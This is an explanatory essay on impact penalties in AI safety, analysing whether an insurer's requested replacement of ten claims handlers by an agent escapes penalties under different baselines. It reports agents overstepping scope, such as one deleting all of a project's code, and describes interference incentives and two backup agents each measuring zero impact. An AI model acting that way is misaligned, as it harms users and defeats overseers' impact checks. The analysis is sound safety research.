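# Why delegation that was asked for escapes impact penalties measured against a baseline

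## Impact penalties and the argument that requested delegation escapes them

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent has moved the world from a reference state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. It addresses what AI safety researchers call the side effects problem, which is that an agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to leave everything else alone. Most of the experiments use small grid worlds with vases, boxes and conveyor belts. A harder case arises when someone asks an agent to take over work that people now do, because the penalty would then count the change the client wanted.

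### Why designers want a penalty on impact in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalize every possible disruption. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimizes it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

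Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The first part concerns the task, and designers find it comparatively easy to write because they have thought about the specific problem they built the agent to solve. The second part concerns how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the task, and it would have to cover everything that could go wrong beyond the task. Lindner and colleagues treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of this second part, which nobody can write out. The approximation depends on an observation from earlier work by Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves.

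An impact penalty is coarse because a change can be both large and welcome. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) concede that designers really want low negative impact, but cannot define the negative impacts ahead of time. They therefore penalize all impact first, then look for ways to allow the impact that designers want. They think this second step is more tractable, since people usually know what they want from the agent much better than they know everything they want it to avoid.

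### The formula, the baselines and the deviation measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty its standard form. At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes in that state, and r is the task reward for that action. The action leads to the next state, sₜ₊₁, which the formula compares with the baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d gives the difference between these two states as a single number, and the penalty weight β sets the penalty per unit of deviation, in units of task reward.

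Some papers write λ or μ where this one has β. Armstrong and Levinstein's version, U = u − μR, has the same form, where u represents the agent's goal and R its impact. They put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on its task.

Three baselines recur in this work. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world at deployment, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every step. Because this baseline is fixed, the penalty also counts changes that other people or natural processes cause, and the agent can lower its penalty by preventing them.

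The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues write it as s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, where the number in brackets marks the step from which the agent does nothing.

The stepwise baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing finished work to restore an earlier state.

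Newer work beyond the grid worlds still compares actions with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the comparison to language-model agents. They take the agent's own score for an action and subtract λ times the amount by which a group of overseers rate that action differently from a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a design for agents that accept correction, the penalty compares actions with a do-nothing action that the agent cannot choose.

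### The insurer's request

Suppose an insurance company employs ten people to handle claims, and it asks an AI agent to take over their jobs, one each quarter, until it has taken over all ten. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organization whose request the agent carries out. The handlers' loss of their jobs is a requested displacement, meaning that people lose a role because the principal asked the agent to take it over. Suppose too that the agent does the work well and breaks no rules.

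The case is simplified but not far-fetched. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven cooperating agents that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to process small claims for spoiled food. They check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, and a person still makes every payout decision. These agents take over steps in a workflow, whereas the agent in the simplified case takes over whole jobs. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported that Allianz Partners, the group's assistance and travel insurance business, planned to cut between 1,500 and 1,800 jobs across Europe and cited AI as a reason. The unit employs more than 22,000 people.

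One might expect an impact penalty to have some bearing on such a request, since ten people losing their posts is a change in the world, and hardly a trivial one for them. There is a short argument that it has none:

1. An impact penalty is meant to restrain side effects only.
2. What the principal asked for is not a side effect.
3. The principal asked the agent to replace the handlers.
4. So the penalty does not restrain their replacement.

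The claim about what the penalty is for has good support. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they wanted an agent to prefer the ways of reaching its goal that have the fewest side effects, not to avoid having any impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make the point with a puzzle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. They write that research on low impact deals with the "do nothing else" part. The entry *low impact* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, goes further and uses the example of painting all cars pink. That would be a very large change to the world, and a much bigger request than ten posts at an insurer. Even so, the entry describes only the hope that a low-impact agent would not do the job with self-replicating machines that carry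 on after the last car is pink.

By at least one common definition, delegation that was asked for is not a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on relative reachability, told the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Breaking a vase is unnecessary for crossing a room, but an agent cannot take over a handler's post unless the handler loses it. Other definitions depend on the designer's intent instead of necessity, and under those too the loss of the posts looks like part of the task. Krakovna also said that the reward function specifies what to do for the task and the impact measure specifies what not to do, which closely fits the argument.

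The insurer asked for an agent in ten posts, but it did not ask to lose its staff's ability to judge claims without the agent, even if the request leads to that. As it stands, the argument therefore covers only the replacement in those ten posts, not its later effects.

Such requests matter most in large numbers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through incremental replacement alone, without a coordinated grab for power by any AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names "accumulated delegation" as one possible route to such a loss. Each handover could be as willing as the insurer's, and a penalty on each agent separately might miss their combined effect. Armstrong and Levinstein already listed, as a known issue with their approach, the risk that many low-impact AIs together have a large impact.

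### Registering and binding

The argument begins with what designers mean the penalty to do and ends with what it in fact does to the agent's choices. That step requires the formula to treat requested changes differently from unrequested ones, and nothing in the deviation term does so. The term compares two states, and neither state includes information about who wanted it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) state explicitly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the baseline represents what happens by default and is therefore independent of the task. By default, ten people go on handling claims. If the deviation measure responds at all to who holds the posts, it may well be above zero when the agent holds them.

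"Restrain" can mean two things. A penalty registers an effect if the effect makes the penalty larger than zero, and it binds if it changes what the agent does.

A penalty can register an effect without binding, and the standard examples show how. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, set the vase beside an omelette. An agent in a hurry breaks the vase on the shortest path to its goal, and could have gone around. An agent that has to make an omelette breaks eggs, and has no other way to do it. Both changes are irreversible. The authors want a penalty that stops the first and permits the second, and they do not get it by having the deviation measure overlook the eggs. They get it from the balance between the penalty and the task reward. Some made-up numbers, with β = 0.5 and the same deviation for the vase as for the eggs, show how this works:

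| Task | What the agent does | Task reward | Deviation | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room | Walks through the vase | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Cross the room | Walks around it | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Make an omelette | Breaks the eggs | 10 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Make an omelette | Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is 1.5 for the vase and 1.5 for the eggs, but it changes the agent's behavior only in the room, where the agent now prefers the detour. In the kitchen the agent still cooks, because its only alternative is to earn nothing.

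More generally, take a plan A that earns more task reward than a plan B but also causes more deviation. Write R for a plan's total task reward and D for its total deviation. The penalty moves the agent from A to B exactly when

β · (D_A − D_B) > R_A − R_B

The inequality is true for the vase (1.5 > 1) but false for the eggs (1.5 > 10). The penalty's effect depends on how much deviation the agent could avoid by switching, compared with how much reward it would give up. Even a large penalty may change nothing if no acceptable alternative avoids it.

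The handlers' posts look much more like the eggs than the vase. If so, the penalty rises above zero when the agent takes the posts. The conclusion that the penalty does not restrain the handlers' replacement may still be true, but only in the sense that the agent takes the posts anyway.

The formula alone does not guarantee the second reading. If β is above 10/3 in the example, the penalty on the eggs exceeds the whole reward for the omelette, so the agent leaves them in the box. An insurer's agent with a heavy enough penalty would likewise decline the posts. But a designer who wants a working agent has reason not to set the weight that high, and Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, choose the highest β that still allows the agent to complete its current task. A weight chosen by that rule can still affect how the agent takes over the ten posts, but it cannot stop the agent from taking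 them, however large the measured deviation, because the rule excludes any weight that would.

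## What makes an effect intended rather than a side effect

Two steps of the argument depend on the word "asked". Step 2 is that what the principal asked for is not a side effect, and step 3 is that the insurer asked for the handlers to be replaced. But people use "asked for" and "intended" for at least four different relations between an effect and a request. Researchers have no agreed definition of a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, calls them difficult and subtle to define, because a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility.

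### Four criteria

Suppose a principal requests a task, and the agent causes an effect E while doing it. Each criterion below gives a condition for E to be a task effect. If E does not meet the condition, it is a side effect by that criterion.

- Wording: the principal named E in the request, or E follows logically from what the principal named.
- Necessity: every plan that would complete the task, out of those open to the agent, brings about E.
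- Consequence: E is the completed task itself, or the completed task causes E.
- Preference: the principal wants E, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The wording criterion is a natural choice when people instruct agents in ordinary language. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the concern as agents changing the world "in ways nobody asked for". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, forbids an assistant to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach that person but must not message them itself. Anyone can check whether the assistant followed such a rule by comparing its actions with the text of the request. But people name very few of the effects a task involves. For example, someone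 who orders an omelette does not usually mention breaking eggs.

OpenAI's vocabulary also fits badly with step 2. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree on a scope, which includes "acceptable side effects" such as money spent or data accessed. OpenAI still calls these side effects even though the user has approved them in advance, so approval alone does not make an effect part of the task.

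Krakovna and colleagues use the necessity criterion, under which breaking the vase is a side effect because it is avoidable, while breaking the eggs is an unavoidable task effect. The criterion applies to each effect separately, which matters in an example from their 2020 paper, where an agent's only extra reward is for being able to return to the starting state. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire both make a return impossible, so the agent loses the same reward either way. Even though making an omelette doesn't require a fire, an agent that has to break an egg anyway then has no reason to avoid one.

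The vase example also shows a gap in the criterion. In the 2018 paper, the agent's objective is to get from A to B "as quickly as possible". Taken literally, a slower detour does not complete that task, so the broken vase would be a task effect after all. Krakovna and colleagues clearly do not take it literally, since they say that the agent can still get to B by taking a bit of extra time. The necessity criterion therefore needs a tolerance for how much worse a plan can be and still count as doing the task. The weight β in the penalty formula stands in for that tolerance.

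Lindner and colleagues make the consequence criterion more exact. They suppose that a designer has a causal graph of the agent and its environment, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the task is to reach a goal state, its consequences are the nodes that arrows lead to from that state. In one of their examples, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The task is to take the vase off the belt, and the consequence is that the vase stays whole. They point out that such consequences are often the reason for the task, and contrast them with instrumental steps, such as opening the front door on the way to the shop.

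This criterion instead counts the broken eggs as a side effect, because they break before there is an omelette and so the omelette does not cause the breakage. It can also count unwanted effects as intended. On AXRP, Krakovna and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed an agent that sets up a nuclear power plant, which then causes pollution, and an agent that finds a cure for cancer, after which people live longer. Both effects result from completing the task. Krakovna said that the pollution is not intended and the longer lives are desirable, but admitted that the good downstream effects of a goal can be hard to separate from side effects. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend their definition to tasks without a distinct goal state. Claims processing is such a task, since new claims keep arriving.

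The preference criterion comes closest to the everyday meaning of "intended". Lindner and colleagues say that side effects occur when the outcome differs from what the system's designer intended. At the insurer, the designer and the principal may be different people, and the argument concerns the principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, distinguishes a principal's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from background standards the principal might not think to mention. A user who wants a bug fixed has working code as a final goal, and would also expect Claude to keep using the same programming language. An insurer that wants cheaper claims handling may likewise expect, without saying so, that its experienced staff will still be there next year.

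### The task part and the environment part of the reward

Lindner and colleagues divide the reward into R^task, for the task, and R^env, for the surroundings. This looks like a formal version of the distinction between intended effects and side effects. Intended effects would then belong to R^task, and R^env would determine how much each side effect matters.

The division goes back to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which connects it with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. Someone who describes an action has to specify what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things is far longer.

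Shah and colleagues try to infer the environment part from the state in which the robot finds the room. They assume that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some time, and their algorithm computes which preferences would best explain the state she left behind. If a fragile vase is still intact where she would often have walked, she probably took care not to break it. The algorithm adds the inferred preferences to the reward the designer specified.

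One of their test cases separates preference from the other three criteria. A toy train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice began, but the robot finds only one, and the train is still running. In the harder version of the test, the robot's specified task is only to be at a purple door. Using up the last battery is not part of that task, is not necessary for reaching the door and does not follow from being there. Alice still wants the robot to use it, because she wants the train to run. Two kinds of penalized agent treated using the battery as a change to avoid, and neither solved the task. One kept the room's features close to their starting values, and the other used relative reachability. The agent with inferred preferences stayed at the door except to deliver the battery.

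Shah and colleagues call the used battery a desirable side effect, so they do not use preference to distinguish intended effects from side effects. Lindner and colleagues also allow for positive side effects, such as an agent discovering a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing something else.

When the method is applied to the insurer, the agent arrives to find ten people handling claims. The company may value having these people, or it may value having its claims handled and have had no other way to do it until now. Both preferences explain the full office equally well. Shah and colleagues had the same problem with the batteries, where a dislike of batteries and a liking for a running train were nearly indistinguishable. The agent can't tell from the state of the office whether the ten posts belong in R^env, at least if the company never had the option of doing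 without them.

Giving the agent a better view of the office would not help either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes observing an effect from recognizing it as a side effect. A robot may observe that it scratched a wall but have no information that the scratch is undesirable. Likewise, an agent at the insurer could have a complete record of who has left but lack the information about the request and the principal that each of the four criteria requires.

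### Three requests to the same agent

Suppose the insurer had worded its request differently, and all ten handlers lost their posts in each case. The table shows whether this loss is a task effect under each criterion.

| Request | Wording | Necessity | Consequence | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the claims team" | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is the completed task | Yes |
| "Process claims at half the cost" | No | Only as far as other savings fall short | No, it comes before the saving | Only if the insurer wants it as a means |
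| "Help the team process claims" | No | No | Only if the help leads the insurer to cut posts | No, unless the insurer secretly wants it |

For "replace the claims team", the criteria agree. Step 3 is true, and step 2 is true almost by definition, because the principal has made the loss of the posts part of the task and no plan can complete the task without it. A principal can ask for something by mistake, and OpenAI tells its models to watch for requests in which the user may have forgotten a "not". Apart from such mistakes, this is the case where the argument is strongest.

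They differ on the request "Process claims at half the cost". The insurer has not mentioned the handlers, and the agent takes over their posts because it chooses to cut costs that way. Whether the choice was necessary depends on the company's accounts. Suppose the ten handlers earn 60,000 a year each, the department's other costs are 300,000, and the agent costs 30,000 to run. The department now spends 900,000 and must get down to 450,000. If the other costs stay the same, 120,000 remains for wages, enough for two handlers, so eight posts have to go. An agent that takes over all ten brings the total down to 330,000, and the last two losses are side effects by the necessity criterion. If the company could also save 120,000 on outside assessors, it could keep four handlers, and only six losses would be necessary.

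The company could instead divide the 120,000 among all ten handlers and employ each of them for a fifth of their present hours. The wage bill would fall by the same amount, and nobody would lose their job entirely. Strictly speaking, then, the halved budget requires a smaller wage bill but doesn't require anyone to leave. Most insurers and many handlers would think this plan a poor way to run a department. But ruling it out means adding that a plan must also be practical, which brings back the question of tolerance that the vase raised.

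With "help the team process claims", full replacement is a side effect by almost every criterion, because the insurer is asking for help for a team that goes on working. The exception is a case where the agent makes the handlers so productive that the company needs only four of them, and the managers, whom the agent does not control, dismiss six. Those six losses result from the help, so by the consequence criterion they would be task effects, even though the insurer asked for something that sounds like the opposite. A designer who exempts everything downstream of a completed task from the penalty would exempt them too.

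Agents already go beyond narrow requests of this sort. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gave participants in a user study a scenario in which the developer of a small task app asks a coding agent to help fix a couple of bugs. The agent rewrites large parts of the front end and renames components, and the developer undoes half the changes and redoes the original fix by hand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports 50 cases of "wrong scope", in which a model gets the task right and then does more than the task covers. One model was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. That deletion is a side effect under all four criteria, and the case is easy to classify because the user set a narrow limit.

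### Chosen means and foreseen by-products

The halved budget is the difficult case because the displacement is neither the goal nor an accident. Philosophers have long distinguished between intended and foreseen harm in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, although causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In the usual example, a terror bomber intends to kill civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees, but does not intend, that just as many civilians will die.

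The doctrine of double effect treats an intended harm as harder to justify than a merely foreseen one, whereas the argument about impact penalties exempts intended effects and penalizes by-products. Showing that the agent took over the posts as a means therefore gives a reason to exempt the displacement from the penalty, but not a reason to think it acceptable.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a test for this distinction that applies to artificial agents. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also certain to produce the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend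 to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Ward and colleagues' test agrees with Krakovna and colleagues' necessity criterion on the vase and the eggs. An agent that knew the vase would break anyway would still want the short path because it is faster, so it does not intend the breakage. An agent that found the eggs already broken in a bowl could skip that step, so it does intend to break them. The two criteria can disagree on the halved budget. If the handlers were certain to leave anyway, the agent would not need to displace them, so their displacement is intended by Ward and colleagues' test. But the agent could have found part of the saving elsewhere, so some of that displacement is unnecessary and counts as a side effect by Krakovna and colleagues' criterion.

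Moreover, the intention is the agent's, while step 3 concerns the insurer. Ward and colleagues make intention depend on the beliefs of whoever acts. If the insurer expected the savings to come from cheaper software and outside assessors, it did not intend any handler to leave, whatever plan the agent then followed. Step 3 is then false, even though the displacement was not accidental.

Even whether the agent intends an effect depends on how one describes the plan, since the same facts about the ten handlers fit two descriptions. One is a chain in which the handler loses the post, so the company stops paying wages, so costs fall. The loss of the post is then a step towards the saving, and the agent intends it. The other is a fork in which the company stops paying wages, which both lowers costs and makes the handler leave. The loss of the post then contributes nothing to the saving, so it counts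 as unintended, like Alice's car.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the means that it seems artificial to call them merely foreseen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. One proposal it describes, by Warren Quinn, would at least avoid the choice between the two drawings. Quinn asks whether someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the purpose, and whether they are harmed at least partly through it. The harm itself need not be useful. Ending the handlers' employment serves the purpose of halving the costs, and it harms the handlers, so Quinn's test would group their displacement with intended harms, whether or not losing the post itself saves any money.

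Asking people which effects seem intended is a risky way to settle the matter. The encyclopedia cites research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. A critic of the layoffs would then be more likely than a supporter to call the layoffs intended, which under the argument would exempt them from the penalty.

### How the description of the task decides the verdict

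The three requests could lead to the same ten empty desks and still receive different verdicts, so the difference must lie in the description of the task. For the necessity criterion this dependence has a simple form. Write Π(T) for the set of available plans that complete a task T, and let T′ be a task that includes all of T and something more. Every plan that completes T′ also completes T, so

Π(T′) ⊆ Π(T)

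An effect that occurs in every plan in Π(T) therefore occurs in every plan in Π(T′). Adding to a request can turn side effects into task effects, but never the reverse. Breaking eggs is a side effect if the task is to make breakfast, because toast would do, but it becomes a task effect if the task is to make an omelette for breakfast. Similarly, the loss of ten posts is a side effect of "process the claims" but a task effect of "process the claims in place of the ten handlers". If a principal specified the whole resulting state of the world, there would be no side effects.

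A request is broad in this sense when it asks for a great deal of change, and the broader it is, the fewer effects are left over as side effects. A vague request, such as "Halve the costs by any means you like", rules out very few plans. Hardly any particular effect is necessary for it, so by the necessity criterion almost everything the agent does to the department is a side effect. By the preference criterion, the insurer did not want ten people to go merely because it did not care how the agent saved the money. One could argue that the effects were intended because the insurer accepted in advance whatever means the agent chose, but permitting those means is weaker than wanting them.

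Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. This is sensible guidance for reading an honest request, but it lets the principal choose how to describe the task. If an insurer openly writes "replace the claims team", none of the displacement counts as a side effect, whether we judge by the request's wording or by what the request requires. All of it counts as a side effect on both tests if the insurer asks only for help and privately hopes for the same result. The claims handlers bear the effect in both cases but have no part in writing the request.

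## What each baseline records when people are replaced

Because the baseline is independent of the task, its only function is to remove from the comparison any outcome the agent did not cause, as Krakovna and colleagues describe in the 2020 paper. If a handler would have retired this year anyway, that handler has also retired in a suitable baseline, so the vacancy adds nothing to the penalty. Everything the agent did cause stays in the comparison, whether or not the principal asked for it.

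Krakovna and colleagues also say when this filtering fails. If the agent gets no reward for its task, only the penalty affects its choices, so doing nothing should be the best policy. If some other policy scores better, the agent has an interference incentive, a reason to meddle with events unrelated to its task. They prove that their own method, which compares the agent with a default policy followed from the start, creates no such incentive in worlds without chance events.

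A baseline can pass this test and still count the loss of the handlers' posts, because the agent causes that loss. Baselines differ considerably in how much of the loss they record, and a small model is enough to show the differences.

### Ten posts in ten quarters

The agent takes over one post at the start of each quarter for ten quarters, and the company never refills a post. Write hₜ for the number of posts that handlers hold in quarter t, and h′ₜ for the number they hold in the baseline. The deviation is the share of posts lost relative to the baseline:

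dₜ = max(h′ₜ − hₜ, 0) / 10

The agent takes one post each quarter, so hₜ = 10 − t. Each total is the sum of dₜ over the ten quarters, without the weight β, so it shows what the penalty measures but not what the agent then does.

This measure tracks the posts directly to make detection easier. A designer who wanted a general penalty would hardly single out jobs at one insurer, and the measures researchers use can miss the posts altogether. But if a total is zero even with this measure, the baseline must be the reason.

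The measure is also deliberately coarse. It counts posts, so incidental changes such as different weather don't affect it. Lindner and colleagues note that in many real environments small disturbances grow, so the world after almost any action soon differs from the world after doing nothing. A measure that included all those differences would penalize everything the agent did. If the penalty had a large weight, the agent would not act at all, and if it had a small one, penalties for harm could not be distinguished from penalties for noise.

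### The starting-state baseline

At deployment the handlers hold all ten posts, so h′ₜ = 10 throughout. The deviation is 0.1 in the first quarter, 0.2 in the second and so on up to 1.0 in the tenth:

0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5

The handover therefore shows up clearly in the total. The total is larger than the share of posts lost, which reaches only 1.0, because each lost post counts once for every quarter it is missing, from ten times for the first post to once for the last.

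The total therefore depends as much on timing as on the number of posts. An agent that took all ten posts in the first quarter would have a total of 10.0, and one that waited until the last would have 1.0, although the same ten people lose their jobs either way. The total also depends on when the counting stops. Each further quarter adds 1.0, so after five years the total would be 15.5.

Deviation from this fixed baseline also includes changes that other people make. Suppose the agent never takes a post, but one handler retires at the start of the third quarter. The idle agent then has a deviation of 0.1 in each of the eight remaining quarters, or 0.8 in total. It could reduce this to zero by preventing the retirement, perhaps by losing the pension forms. This is an interference incentive in the 2020 paper's sense, since the agent has no task here.

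Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world for this problem in the 2018 paper. In it, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt on the way. With the starting-state baseline, the agent removed the sushi under two of the three deviation measures they tried. These were relative reachability, which measures how many states have become harder to reach, and attainable utility, which measures how far the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the agent left the sushi alone under all three measures.

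The third measure avoided the interference only because its penalty was the same for every action. It measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The sushi leaves its starting position whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. A similar measure at the insurer, based only on whether the company could still return to its original staff, would reach its maximum with the first irreversible departure. The other nine handlers could then leave without increasing the penalty.

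The 2020 paper repeats the sushi test with a reward for keeping future tasks achievable. An agent with this reward and no baseline interfered once per episode on average. Krakovna and colleagues then used a baseline to filter out the future tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and the agent stopped interfering. When they replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimate, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

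Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline from the rest of their review because the degree of stagnation it encourages seems undesirable in the real world. Its one attraction for the handlers is that its total, unlike those of the other two baselines, does not depend on a guess about what the company would otherwise have done.

### The inaction baseline and what the insurer would have done anyway

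If the handlers would have stayed in their posts without the agent, the inaction baseline also has h′ₜ = 10 throughout, and the total is again 5.5. The two baselines give different totals when something else would have changed the staff. If the agent takes over the post of the handler who retires at the start of the third quarter, and does so in that same quarter, the inaction baseline has only nine handlers at work from then on, and the total falls to 4.7. The difference of 0.8 equals the penalty that the idle agent wrongly incurred under the starting-state baseline, so the filter works as intended in this case.

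The same filter can remove the whole takeover from the penalty. Suppose that without this agent, the company would have given the same posts to a rival system in the same quarters. Then h′ₜ = 10 − t, which equals hₜ, so the total penalty is zero even though ten people have lost their jobs to the agent.

Between these extremes, the total depends on when the rival would have arrived. If it would have started four quarters later and worked at the same pace, the deviation rises to 0.4 in the fourth quarter and stays there, for a total of 3.4 over the ten quarters. If the count continues until the rival would have finished, the total reaches 4.0 and stops growing, because ten posts have each been lost four quarters early. When people would have been replaced anyway, the inaction baseline records only how much sooner it happened.

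The formula has no term for the insurer's wishes, but they still affect the baseline because they influence what the insurer would do if the agent sat idle. An insurer that wants its handlers replaced will probably look for another way to do it. In the usual example, by contrast, nobody else would break the vase if the robot walked around it.

This gives the argument for exemption some unexpected support. Displacement that a determined principal asked for will often register less than displacement nobody wanted, because the principal would have got it elsewhere. If the insurer had asked only for help with claims and the agent had taken over the posts anyway, no rival would have been about to do the same, and the total would be the full 5.5. But the support is limited, because the lower total depends on whether the principal had an alternative, not on whether it asked. The first agent able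 to do the job would register 5.5 however clearly the company had asked, because the company would have had nobody else to turn to.

The total also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Since the AI's owners certainly mean to use it, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and their baseline is the world given that the gas did so. They note in a footnote that people would then probably just try again. If the insurer tried again one quarter later, the handlers would be only one post better off in each quarter, and the total would drop from 5.5 to 1.0. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers might prevent the AI from taking such later attempts into account, but leave the details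 for other work.

Krakovna and colleagues use a baseline in which the agent is present but takes no action. Lindner and colleagues note that this world differs slightly from one without the agent, since an agent's mere presence can have effects. Managers who have already paid for an agent might wait a year for it to start working, while managers who never had one might sign with another supplier in the first week. The ten handlers would then keep their posts longer in the world with the idle agent, so the same takeover would count as a larger impact when measured against that world.

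In practice, someone has to estimate these baseline outcomes. In the 2018 paper's grid worlds, a perfect model of the environment gave the outcome of doing nothing. In the 2020 paper, the agents learned that outcome from experience, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where they had not yet tried doing nothing. An insurer's agent that made the same assumption would predict that the handlers stay, and would register 5.5 even if a rival's contract were lying on the manager's desk. A better forecaster would register zero. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that their AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, so the agent's forecast of the labor market would determine which figure it registered. Nobody could check that forecast afterwards, because the outcome of doing nothing would never be observed.

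Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would have stepped in. The average over the two cases is 2.75, which matches neither. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a person walks into a room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. They want the agent to let this happen on those occasions and keep the vase safe on the others, so they would compare the outcome with what was going to happen this time, not with an average. Designers can do this in a simulation by fixing the random events in advance, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere.

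### Two agents that are each other's backup

The rival system may itself have an impact penalty. Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice the problem this creates when two AIs share a task and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its own impact is close to zero, because its inaction would change almost nothing, even though the two together may change a great deal.

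In the ten-post model, suppose one agent takes the posts in the odd quarters, another takes those in the even quarters, and each would fill in for the other. If the odd-quarter agent did nothing, its partner would take all ten posts on the same schedule, so the odd-quarter agent's total is zero. The partner's total is zero for the same reason. Measured against a world with neither agent, the pair's total is 5.5.

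This differs from the worry that many small impacts add up to a large one, because the measured impacts here sum to zero however many posts are involved. Each agent's contribution is counted in the other's baseline. The company doesn't need to plan this. Any insurer that keeps a second supplier in reserve, as a careful purchasing department might, would create the same situation.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to deal with joint impact by making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Suppose each agent calculates as though its partner did not exist and counts only the five posts it takes itself. The odd-quarter agent then has a total of 3.0 and the even-quarter agent 2.5, which together account for the full 5.5.

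The sums are correct because posts can be added together. Some effects occur only when both agents act, and for those the remedy can make things worse. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use such an effect in another part of their paper. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own output would have little effect. Together they hit the asteroid. At the insurer, the company might close its claims office only once the last handler has gone. Either agent alone would leave five handlers there, so neither would register the closure. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch for one particular problem, not a guarantee that there are no others.

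### The stepwise baseline and delayed losses

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing in that quarter only. At the start of quarter t, the agent already has t − 1 posts and the handlers have 11 − t. If the agent does nothing, they keep 11 − t, and if it takes the next post, they have 10 − t. The deviation is 0.1 every time, and the total is

10 × 0.1 = 1.0

Once the agent has taken a post, the loss of that post is part of the default, whether the agent took it last quarter or ten years ago. The total is the same for a fast takeover as for a slow one, and it does not grow after the tenth quarter. If a handler would have retired anyway in the quarter when the agent took that handler's post, the total is 0.9. If a rival stood ready to take each post in the same quarter, the total is zero, as it is with the inaction baseline.

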